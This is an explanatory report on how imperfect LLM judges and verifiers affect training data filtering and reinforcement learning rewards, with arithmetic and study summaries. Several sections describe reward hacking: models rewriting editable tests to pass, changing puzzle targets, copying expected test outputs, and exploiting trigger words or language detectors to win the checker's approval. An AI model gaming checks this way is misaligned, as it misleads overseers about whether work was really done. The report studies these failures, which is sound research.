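When no fixed procedure can label an output, a developer can still test a judge for contradictions. Feng and colleagues asked judges to compare two answers, then asked again with the answers in the opposite order. If a judge picks a different answer the second time, at least one of its verdicts is wrong, whichever answer is better.

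The harder half of the test used six answers to each question, all from the same model, as in rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Judges compared the answers in pairs and saw each pair in both orders. Even the best judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave contradictory verdicts on nearly a quarter of these pairs. When two verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so roughly 12% or more of these judges' verdicts must have been wrong. The error rate could be much higher, because the test can't detect a mistake that a judge makes in both orders.

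Human labels are a weaker standard here than on math or code, because people in the same study contradicted themselves on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model agreed with expert labels on 60% of 92 pairs, where guessing would score 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from chance. The estimate for human judges was 77%, which suggests that people can recognize a better proposal but often disagree.

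More recent models have not done better. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reported a rerun with three of them in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored close to chance, and one scored below it.

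## What does judge-based filtering do to a training set?

When developers train a model on the outputs a judge accepts, the model learns only from those outputs and doesn't receive the judge's verdicts. A filter can't add outputs, so it can only make some kinds of output more common and others rarer.

### How a filter reweights the data

Suppose output y to task x makes up a share p(x, y) of the unfiltered set, and the judge accepts it with probability A(x, y). Then

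share after filtering = p(x, y) × A(x, y) / acceptance rate.

Dividing by the acceptance rate makes the new shares add up to 1. An output's share grows if its chance of being accepted is above the average for all outputs, and shrinks if it is below. In the running example, the share of correct outputs is multiplied by 0.9/0.48 and the share of wrong ones by 0.3/0.48, so the accepted set has a precision of 56%.

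Equivalently, filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong outputs by TPR/FPR. For this judge, TPR/FPR is 3, so a ratio of 3 to 7 becomes 9 to 7.

The formula implies that filtering changes a training set in three ways. It lets in wrong examples when the judge accepts wrong outputs, and it loses correct examples when the judge rejects right ones. It also changes the mix of tasks, because tasks with higher acceptance rates make up a larger share of the set after filtering. Even a perfect judge would shift the mix toward easy tasks, because the model gets more of them right.

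### Easy and hard tasks in one set

Suppose a model produces 500 outputs on easy tasks, where it is right 80% of the time, and 500 on hard tasks, where it is right 10% of the time. The judge accepts 40% of the incorrect outputs in both groups (FPR 0.4). It accepts 95% of the correct outputs on easy tasks and 60% on hard ones (TPR 0.95 and 0.6), since judges tend to reject correct solutions more often as problems get harder.

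| | Easy | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Correct outputs | 400 | 50 | 450 |
| Correct and accepted | 380 | 30 | 410 |
| Wrong and accepted | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Accepted set | 420 | 210 | 630 |
| Precision | 90% | 14% | 65% |

The accepted set is 65% correct overall but only 14% correct on hard tasks, where the model would train on about six wrong answers for every right one.

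A filter based on the labels would keep 450 outputs, 50 of them on hard tasks. The LLM judge's set has 210 hard examples, but 180 of them are wrong, so it has only 30 correct hard examples compared with 50 in the label-filtered set. The judge's set would still look better if we compared only the mix of tasks, because hard tasks make up a third of it and only a ninth of the label-filtered set.

An audit of a random sample from the accepted set would show a precision of about 65%, but it would miss the lower precision on hard tasks unless the auditor measured them separately. For the accepted hard examples to match the precision of the whole set, the judge's false positive rate on hard tasks would have to fall from 40% to about 3.6%.

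A developer might try to restore the balance by sampling each task until the judge accepts an answer, so that the set contains equal numbers of easy and hard examples. If the tasks within each group were equally difficult, the set's precision would be the average of 90% and 14%, or about 52%. The share of wrong examples would rise from 35% to about 48%.

Filtering out hard tasks can still produce a better model than keeping them by giving away the answers. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained a small model to find security vulnerabilities in code. A larger model wrote eight analyses of each piece of code. An LLM judge with access to the known vulnerability accepted the analyses that identified the right cause, and they dropped any code for which no analysis passed. This removed many of the subtle cases. To keep those cases, they also tried giving the larger model the answer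 and asking for an analysis that led to it. The model trained on the filtered set correctly handled about three times as many pairs of vulnerable and repaired code as the model trained on the answer-guided analyses. The second model had learned to name vulnerabilities that were not in the code.

### What preference pairs teach

Preference training needs a rejected output as well as an accepted one, so both kinds of judge error affect the data. In the running example, the accepted set has 270 correct outputs and 210 wrong ones, and the rejected set has 30 correct and 490 wrong. Drawing one output from each set independently gives four kinds of pair, depending on whether each output is correct or wrong.

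| Accepted output | Rejected output | Share of pairs | What the pair favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong | 53% | The right answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | 41% | The wrong answer that the judge accepted |
| Correct | Correct | 3% | The judge's preferred form of a right answer |
| Wrong | Correct | 2.5% | The wrong answer over the right one |

Reversed pairs are rare because this judge rejects few correct outputs. Among pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the judge orders 95% correctly, so the data looks clean.

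Pairs of wrong answers are the larger problem. Suppose two attempts at the sum of primes below 20, which is 77, give 78 with tidy working and 75 with untidy working, and the judge accepts only the first. Training on that pair makes tidy working that ends in 78 more likely. Such pairs may still teach something useful if the judge favors near misses, but they train the model to produce convincing mistakes if the judge favors answers that merely look right.

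Both outputs in a pair usually answer the same task, so the proportions depend on the task's difficulty. With the judge from the two-group example, 68% of pairs on easy tasks would be in the right order and 7% would contain two wrong answers. On hard tasks, 13% would be in the right order, 80% would contain two wrong answers, and 6% would be reversed.

In the GSM8K experiment, Zhou built pairs this way from the model's own answers and verdicts. If the untrained model's 21% accuracy and 65% false positive rate held on the training questions, and the draws were independent, about 70% of the pairs would contain two wrong answers. Training on the pairs chosen by the judge raised the acceptance rate by 14 points without improving accuracy. When Zhou instead chose the pairs by exact match, with the same training method and data, accuracy rose by 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy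 barely changed. The harm therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from preference training itself.

### Choosing one answer from many

Developers often use best-of-N selection, in which they draw several answers to each task and keep one that the judge accepts. This widens the gap between acceptance and accuracy even when no model is trained.

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of answering each task correctly, and the judge has the running example's error rates. The developer picks an answer at random from those the judge accepts, or from all the answers if it accepts none.

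| Answers per task | Tasks with an accepted answer | Accuracy of the chosen answer | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 30% | 18 |
| 2 | 73% | 43% | 30 |
| 4 | 93% | 53% | 40 |
| 16 | Almost 100% | 56% | 44 |

Selection here improves the judge's score faster than it improves accuracy. Accuracy levels off at 56%, the precision of the accepted set, while the acceptance rate approaches 100%.

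Results are worse when tasks differ in difficulty. If the model always solves 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest, drawing more answers leaves accuracy at 30%. But a judge with a false positive rate of 0.3 will accept at least one of 16 wrong answers with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%. Nearly every unsolvable task therefore yields an accepted answer, and the gap between judged and true accuracy approaches 70 points.

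Zhou found a similar pattern in code. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent programming problems and then judged them itself. Unit tests hidden from the judge supplied the labels. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 16, the gap between the judge and the tests grew from 20 points to 58.8 (95% confidence interval 51 to 67), while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

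These figures imply that the judge accepted a program for about 88% of the problems when it had 16 candidates for each problem. If a developer had used the accepted programs as training data, at least two thirds of the solutions in that data would have been wrong.

A larger judge, Qwen3-8B, narrowed the gap at 16 candidates to 37.8 points on the same programs. On 30 competition math problems, where a different model judged its own answers, the gap was 34.8 points.

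### A ceiling on resampling

A system can also keep sampling until the judge accepts an answer. For a task with base accuracy a, the chance that the accepted answer is right is

a × TPR / (a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR).

This formula does not include the number of attempts. More attempts raise the chance that the system ends up with an accepted answer, but not the chance that the accepted answer is right. The ceiling is 56% in the running example and 14% on the hard tasks in the two-group example.

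If the judge returns a score, a stricter threshold can raise the ceiling on precision. Suppose the running example's judge accepts 30% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones at a higher threshold. Out of 1,000 outputs, it would accept 90 correct ones and 14 wrong ones, for a precision of 87%. The system would need about ten attempts per accepted answer instead of two, so extra sampling does help when it is used to replace the outputs that a stricter threshold rejects.

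How much a stricter threshold can improve precision depends on the outputs with the highest scores. If almost all of them are correct, a strict enough threshold gives nearly perfect precision. If some wrong answers score as high as any right answer, no threshold can remove them without also removing all the right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a theoretical result showing that this limit is set by the judge's ROC curve, which plots the TPR against the FPR as the threshold changes, in the region where the FPR is near zero. Measurements made with little sampling can't predict the limit.

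The limit is hard to measure. Suppose a developer tests a very strict threshold on 700 wrong outputs and the judge accepts none of them. By the 3/n rule, the FPR could still be as high as about 0.4%. If the judge accepts only 5% of correct outputs at that threshold and the base accuracy is 30%, its precision could be between 83% and 100%.

### Evidence that removing wrong answers helps little

The arithmetic gives the number of wrong examples in a training set, but not how much they harm the model. In one large set of experiments, removing wrong examples made little difference to accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

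*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) studies how to build training data for reasoning models. A strong "teacher" model writes out its reasoning and answers to many questions, and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate them. To test answer filters, the researchers generated 63,200 answers, applied each filter, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 of the answers that remained. They compared each student with one trained on a random half of the unfiltered answers and one trained on the full set.

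On math data, a student trained on all 63,200 answers averaged 41.9% across eight benchmarks in math, code and science. Training on a random half of the answers gave 41.6%, and training on answers verified by a GPT model gave 40.0%. Some filters did slightly better than random selection on code and science data, but none clearly beat using all the answers, so the final recipe does not filter answers.

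Other comparisons from the same project gave mixed results.

| Training data | Filter | Measure | Filtered | Unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math answers, 7B student | GPT verification | Average of eight benchmarks | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| Earlier mixed dataset, 7B student | Answer checks and unit tests | Average of the benchmarks | 41.9% | 45.0% |
| Earlier mixed dataset, 32B student | Answer checks and unit tests | Average of the benchmarks | 64.5% | 62.1% |
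| Code answers, 7B student | Unit tests written by GPT-4o-mini | LiveCodeBench | 36.0% | 38.5% |

Filtering helped only the 32B student. The last row is relevant to LLM judges because a language model wrote the tests, so the filter may have had errors.

One possible reason for these results is that filtering changes the mix of tasks. A teacher makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, so a filter that removes wrong answers also removes hard questions. Guha and colleagues found that hard questions are valuable. For code, the best way they found to choose questions was to keep those a language model had rated most difficult, and for math and science it was to keep those that drew the longest answers. If hard questions help more than wrong answers hurt, removing both can lower accuracy.

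A filter that rejects too many correct answers can also hurt the student model. The project filtered an earlier dataset with an LLM judge, which kept 114,000 examples, and separately with Math-Verify, a rule-based answer checker, which kept 83,000. The student trained on the judge's set scored 89.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark and 44.0% on a 30-question competition exam, compared with 82.2% and 22.7% for the student trained on the checker's set. The more lenient filter was the better choice for this purpose, but the comparison doesn't show that the judge's verdicts were better, because the two sets differ in size as well as in accuracy.

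These results come from a strong teacher. A long solution that ends in the wrong number may still contain many sound steps that a small student can learn from. Wrong answers from a weak model, or from the student itself, may be less useful for training.

*Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a model that judges answers to questions about images. The researchers built pairs of a better and a worse answer in two ways. In one version, the better answer was the one the model gave most often in 16 attempts, which could be wrong. In the other, it was the answer that matched the dataset's label. They then trained the judge on its own written reasoning from the cases where it picked the better answer in both possible orders.

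The majority-vote set produced the better judge, by an average of 8.6% on one group of reasoning questions and 9.5% on one group of questions about images. The advantage came partly from the set's size, because more examples survived the filter. When the researchers cut it to the size of the other set, the advantage shrank but did not disappear. They suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons, such as style, so a correct label doesn't guarantee reasoning worth imitating. The researchers trained only a judge in this experiment, and a model trained to solve problems might respond differently.

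### When about 1% of bad examples is enough

A very small number of wrongly accepted examples can do serious harm if they all demonstrate the same way of cheating. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a simple environment where a model must combine a few numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model writes its solution in one file, and a second file contains the test that checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can pass either by solving the puzzle or by changing the test. A separate check that the model cannot edit shows whether the solution is correct.

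OpenAI's o4-mini produced about 16,000 solutions, and the 15,599 that passed the editable test were kept. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find a solution. About 1.2% of the accepted solutions, or fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. The filter was a program, not an LLM judge, but it made the same kind of error as a judge that accepts one particular type of wrong answer.

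The researchers first trained eight small models by reinforcement learning alone, with the editable test as the reward. Two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on the filtered solutions and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, at their peak, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated, and two smaller models cheated less than 20% of the time.

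Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning prevented the problem in a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With identical reinforcement learning, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy tested. This is good evidence that the cheating examples caused the problem.

Fine-tuning also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct nearly always rewrote the test so that it accepted anything. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to cheat without fine-tuning, changed the puzzle instead. When asked to reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, it found a combination that made 175 and changed the target to 175.

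The behavior spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, the researchers showed the models a few of the tests and looked for solutions that simply copied the expected results. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of these among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 3% to 38% during training. An LLM judge classified the solutions, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

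Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of the share of cheating examples by fine-tuning three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating. Larger shares made the models start cheating sooner. With 5%, the cheating rate leveled off at about 19% for Qwen2.5-3B and about 40% for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. With 10% or 20%, both models reached between 45% and 52%. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached about 80% at all three shares, although it had cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the original data.

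Ordinary quality checks could easily have missed the problem. The filtered set was almost 99% correct, so an auditor who drew 59 random examples, enough to show that under 5% were wrong, would have found no cheating about half the time. Testing the models after fine-tuning would not have helped much either, because they almost never cheated at that point. Cheating appeared within the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, once the reward began to favor it.

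The timing helps to reconcile this experiment with *OpenThoughts*, which measured accuracy straight after fine-tuning. The type of error also differs. Ordinary wrong answers contain many unrelated mistakes, and a later reward that checks the answers will discourage most of them. The cheating examples all taught an exploitable error, a method that worked on any puzzle, and the later reward had the same flaw as the filter. The share of wrong examples in a training set is therefore a poor guide to the harm they can do. A developer also needs to know whether those examples share a feature that later training will reward.

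### Filtering tasks instead of outputs

A judge can also decide which tasks belong in a training set. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used one to select tasks for training a coding agent, by reinforcement learning, to fix bugs in real software. Each task has a bug report, tests that determine the reward, and a reference fix. The team started with 21,099 tasks from three public datasets and ran the tests on the code before and after the reference fix. They removed the tasks that didn't work at all, which left 17,861.

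An LLM judge then checked whether the report, the tests and the fix agreed. It looked for weak tests by writing plausible but wrong fixes and running the tests on them, and for overly strict tests by writing correct fixes that differed from the reference. Its verdicts therefore rested partly on the results of running code.

In one task, the bug report said that a function for inverting images crashed on black-and-white pictures. The only test that counted toward the reward called the function without checking its result, so a patch that returned the picture unchanged received full reward.

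The judge flagged 5,351 tasks (30%) because their tests passed a wrong fix, and another 3,143 because their tests failed a correct one. It accepted 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose bug reports it first rewrote to mention something the tests required.

Liu and colleagues trained the same 4-billion-parameter model on two sets of 7,500 tasks. One was the accepted set, and the other contained tasks that had passed the first check but that the judge had mostly rejected, with their original bug reports. Training on the accepted set gave better results on SWE-bench Verified at all five points compared during training. By step 250, the model had also mastered 35.3% of the tasks in the accepted set, compared with 23.8% in the other. A task counted as mastered once all eight attempts in a group had solved it.

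This result supports the judge's verdicts, but it probably overstates the benefit of filtering. Without the judge, a developer would train on the whole pool, 42% of which the judge accepted, rather than on a set of mostly rejected tasks. The accepted set also had the rewritten bug reports, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing tasks from the effect of repairing them. However, the judge had rejected too few tasks from one of the three datasets to fill the comparison set, so 657 of the comparison set's 7,500 tasks were accepted ones, which would make the measured difference smaller. Most of the paper's comparisons also use only one training run per condition.

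The judge also shifted the mix of tasks. It accepted 59% of the tasks from one dataset but only 34% and 40% from the other two, so the first dataset's share grew from 20% of the pool to 28% of the accepted set. The researchers gave the comparison set the same proportions, so this shift can't explain the difference in results.

A second experiment isolates the effect of weak tests more cleanly. The team took 4,889 of the tasks whose tests had accepted a wrong fix and had a language model strengthen the tests. They then trained two models on the same tasks, one with the original tests and the other with the stronger ones. After 200 steps, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of the SWE-bench Verified problems. The other model solved at most 55.5% in its first 350 steps.

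The weaker, original tests made progress look faster during training. By step 250, the model trained with them appeared to have mastered 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model trained with stronger tests. Some of that apparent mastery probably came from wrong fixes that the weaker tests accepted.

The judge rejected all 4,889 of these tasks, so filtering alone would have discarded them. Strengthening the tests made 92% of the tasks in this category usable again.

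## What happens when the judge's verdict is the reward?

In reinforcement learning, each update changes the outputs that the judge grades next, so wrong answers that the judge accepts can become more common during training. This ruined the model in some experiments and made almost no difference in others.

### How GRPO turns verdicts into updates

Most of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its reasoning model R1, or a close variant. It repeats four steps:

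1. The model writes a group of outputs for the same task, often 8 or 16.
2. The judge gives each output a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the output's "advantage".
4. An update makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely.

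Suppose the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20 and writes eight answers, and the judge accepts two of them, 77 (correct) and 78 (incorrect). The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Both accepted answers get an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and the six rejected ones get about −0.6. The update therefore makes both 77 and 78 more likely.

If the judge accepts all eight answers, or rejects all eight, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

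### Why the signal depends on J

Assume that the judge's errors are random, so that its chance of accepting an output depends only on whether the output is correct. A correct output then earns an average reward equal to the TPR, and a wrong one earns the FPR. Subtracting the group average lowers both by the same amount, so the difference between them is still TPR − FPR, which is J. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

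average advantage of correct outputs − average advantage of wrong outputs = J / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, or √(A(1 − A)) for an acceptance rate A.

The judge in the running example has a J of 0.6 and accepts 48% of outputs, so σ is 0.50 and the difference is 1.2. A perfect judge would give a difference of 2.2 on the same outputs.

Rad and colleagues use this difference to work out how the share of wrong outputs, p, changes during training. In their model, a score z determines p through an S-shaped curve. Averaging the update over right and wrong outputs changes z in proportion to p(1 − p) × J/σ. Converting the change in z into a change in p multiplies it by p(1 − p) again, so

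change in p per update ∝ −(J / σ) × p²(1 − p)².

Everything on the right-hand side except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. When J is positive, wrong outputs become rarer until they disappear. When J is zero, right and wrong outputs have the same average advantage, and p only drifts at random. When J is negative, wrong outputs replace the right ones.

In this model, a judge with a positive J slows training but doesn't change where it ends. By the formula, the judge in the running example needs about 1.7 times as many updates as a perfect judge to raise accuracy from 30% to 90%. A task the model never solves stays unsolved, because when p is 1 there are no correct outputs to reward and the change is zero.

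The prediction of an unchanged endpoint holds only when training has no penalty for moving too far from the starting model, and many developers add one. Rad and colleagues show that training with this penalty settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so random errors reduce the final accuracy as well as slowing training.

### A test with random errors

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program's unit tests and then randomly flipped some of the results at chosen error rates. They did five runs of 1,410 updates for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on its first attempt.

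| J | FPR | TPR | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction where the model predicted. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy settings would eventually catch up with the clean one.

The two settings with a J of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart, and the one with false positives did worse. Rad and colleagues link this gap to how fast errors disappear late in training, but that part of their analysis favors a judge that never rejects a correct answer, and that judge did worse here.

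Dividing by σ is a more likely reason. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, the judge with an FPR of 0.7 accepts 74% of outputs, so σ is 0.44 and J/σ is about 0.7. The judge with no false positives accepts only 4%, so σ is 0.19 and J/σ is about 1.6. Although both judges have the same J, the one with no false positives therefore gives a signal more than twice as strong early in training. The formula is only approximate for groups of eight.

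### Errors a model can learn to trigger

A model can't learn to exploit random errors, because no change in its outputs makes a false positive more likely. Systematic errors depend on some property of the output, which the model can change.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* compares the two kinds of error on adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check every answer exactly, so the researchers could add one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker and measure true accuracy throughout training. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 updates with groups of four answers. The table shows their accuracy on 500 new problems.

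| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common equation format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
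| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and systematic false negatives caused delay, in which accuracy rose more slowly but ended fairly close to the clean result. OLMo had the largest shortfall, 13.5 points, when the checker rejected half of the model's correct answers.

Even when the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, the models still learned, but later. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which made the language detector misidentify their language.

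With the near-miss error, learning stopped within about 50 updates because nearly every answer was close enough for the checker to accept, which made nearly every advantage zero. Accuracy stayed well above its starting level because getting close to the right answer required mostly correct arithmetic.

"Certainly" and "python" had very different results, though they seem like the same flaw. Models trained with "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise normal solution, while those trained with "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. For the example above, whose answer is 79.637, one such output gave −33.0534. The reward for "python" also reinforced this behavior, and the models lost the ability to do the sums.

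No one could have predicted this collapse from J. The "python" checker accepts every correct answer, so its TPR is always 1 and its J is never below zero. If its errors had been random, training would at worst have made no progress.

### Why a low starting error rate can mislead

To predict which triggers do harm, the researchers use the perfect checker to compute each output's advantage, then average it over the outputs that contain a given trigger. They call this average the trigger's conditional advantage. Suppose half of all outputs are correct, so that a correct one has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. If ten outputs contain a trigger and six of them are correct, its conditional advantage is (6 − 4)/10, or +0.2, whereas with only four correct it is −0.2.

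They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

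Phrases that tend to accompany correct answers spread along with them, and accuracy plateaus once the checker accepts almost everything. Whether a phrase that tends to accompany wrong answers spreads depends on how common it is. "Let me verify" was rare enough that the reward for correct answers displaced it. "Reason step by" was common enough to spread, and the model ended up repeating the instructions in its prompt instead of answering. Each phrase had only one training run, so the pattern across all 51 is stronger evidence than any single result.

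About four in five answers were wrong at the start, so the checker for "reason step by" began with an FPR of at most about 16% and a J of at least 0.84. That J is better than those of most of the LLM judges described earlier, but training with the checker still destroyed the model's accuracy.

A second experiment supports the same point more directly. The researchers halved the near-miss range, so that the checker accepted near misses only when they were too high, or only when they were too low. The narrower checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but produced worse models, probably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate every time.

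The harm also depends on the model being trained. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python", so the flaw involving that word had no effect on it. But when the checker accepted near misses, the model's accuracy fell at most of the tolerances tested, while the other two models had plateaued. Qwen's accuracy probably fell because it could already get close to the right answer, so the reward did little to push it toward exact answers.

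A trigger must also work reliably for models to learn to exploit it. When the checker accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, the models didn't learn to use the trigger. The main results held for a larger model, OLMo3-32B. However, the errors were all artificial, and a real judge is likely to have several at once.

### Errors that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* tests naturally occurring errors. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, has about three unit tests per problem, and a later project wrote about 100 more for each. The study trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 problems, using the original tests as the reward in one condition and only the extra tests in the other. Each condition had five runs of 400 updates. The study preregistered its main comparison and the largest acceptable loss, 1.5 points, before the training runs began.

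The training reward was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra tests. On 292 held-out problems, scored with the extra tests, the two conditions differed by 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74), so any loss of accuracy was probably under one point. The loss also stayed within the 1.5-point limit for two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families.

The models apparently never learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow, even in runs of 800 updates. Untrained models were already writing programs with the same wrong outputs. On the problem with the most bugs of this kind, all 55 buggy programs that earned a reward were different, so there was no single trick to reinforce. When a correct program and a buggy one in the same group both passed, they got the same advantage, so the update didn't favor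 the buggy one.

This result may not extend to larger models or harder tasks. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, weak tests did hold back a larger coding agent, though only on tasks whose tests were already known to accept a wrong fix.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied random errors on the same MBPP problems with Qwen3-8B. For each group of outputs, they reversed all the test results with probability q, choosing at random each time. Late in training, the average score on 90 validation problems was within 1 point of the result without these errors at every q tested up to 20%, and about 2 points below it at 30%. At 40% it fell substantially. The intervals are wide, and the one at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

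Reversing all the verdicts in a group negates every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the model gets the right update 80% of the time and the exact opposite 20% of the time, so on average 60% of the signal remains. With q = 0.2, J is also 1 − 2q = 0.6.

Random errors with the same J can still have different effects. Plesner and colleagues got a best score of 0.90 without noise, 0.89 when they reversed the verdicts for 10% of whole groups, and 0.86 when they reversed the verdicts for 10% of individual outputs. Reversing a single verdict changes how the outputs in a group compare with one another, and dividing by the standard deviation can enlarge the effect. They did only a few runs of each kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

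### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a much less reassuring conclusion. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems whose stored answers were wrong. The model itself had generated these answers, so they were mistakes it already tended to make.

Earlier work reported that training on a dataset of entirely wrong labels lowered MATH-500 scores by less than 5 points. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4% of those "wrong" labels were correct. After they removed these, a model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 9.0 points lower than one trained on correct labels. Across benchmarks, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

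The training reward did not reveal that the labels were wrong. It was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones, because the model could easily produce answers it already favored.

Human labeling mistakes had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang corrected the error-ridden sample of 600 database-query tasks mentioned earlier. Five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher when trained on the corrected version than when trained on the original.

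### How far the type of error explains the conflict

These studies measured different kinds of error, which explains much of their disagreement. The formula from Rad and colleagues applies to one task at a time, so J matters on each task as well as on average.

With Plesner and colleagues' random reversals, J is the same on every problem and stays positive until half of the groups are reversed. A weak test suite usually still accepts correct programs, so J on a problem is rarely negative, even if many buggy programs pass. But when a label is wrong, the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts a particular wrong one, so J on that problem is negative and training pushes the model toward the mistake. The average J across all problems can still be high even if 10% of the labels are wrong.

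Trigger words are even worse because the model can use the same ones to earn the reward on every problem. The more it uses them, the less the reward depends on getting the answer right.

| Error | Can one habit exploit it everywhere? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random reversals of whole groups | No | About 2 points lost at a rate of 30% |
| Weak unit tests | No such habit appeared | 0.20 points, with 8.37 points of extra training reward |
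| Wrong labels from the model's own mistakes | No, each applies to one problem | 1.5 to 9.8 points lost |
| A word that guarantees acceptance | Yes | From about 20 points lost to almost complete collapse |

Some results don't fit this explanation. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that reversed the rewards on a random share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where J is 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. They penalized movement away from the starting model and omitted a common limit on the size of each update, and both choices may have made the drops larger.

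### Real judges as the reward

An LLM judge can make all of these errors at once. Plesner and colleagues compared two judges that predicted, without running the code, whether each program would pass its tests. Qwen3-8B started with an average score of 0.49. When trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.87, close to the 0.90 it reached with real test results. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65, while the reward from the judge kept rising.

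Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. Each judge had only one run, and by the end the two judges were grading outputs from different models, so the experiment can't show which property of the smaller judge caused the decline.

*VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for judges that see a reference answer, includes a broader comparison. Gupta and Joshi report that training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the model worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. The accuracy needed for training to help is somewhere between those figures, and it may differ for other tasks and models.

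The 81% figure is surprisingly high for a judge that does harm. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it would correspond to a J of 0.62, about the same as that of the judge in the running example. If its errors had been random, the 81% judge should have improved the model, so either its errors were systematic or they became more frequent as the model changed.

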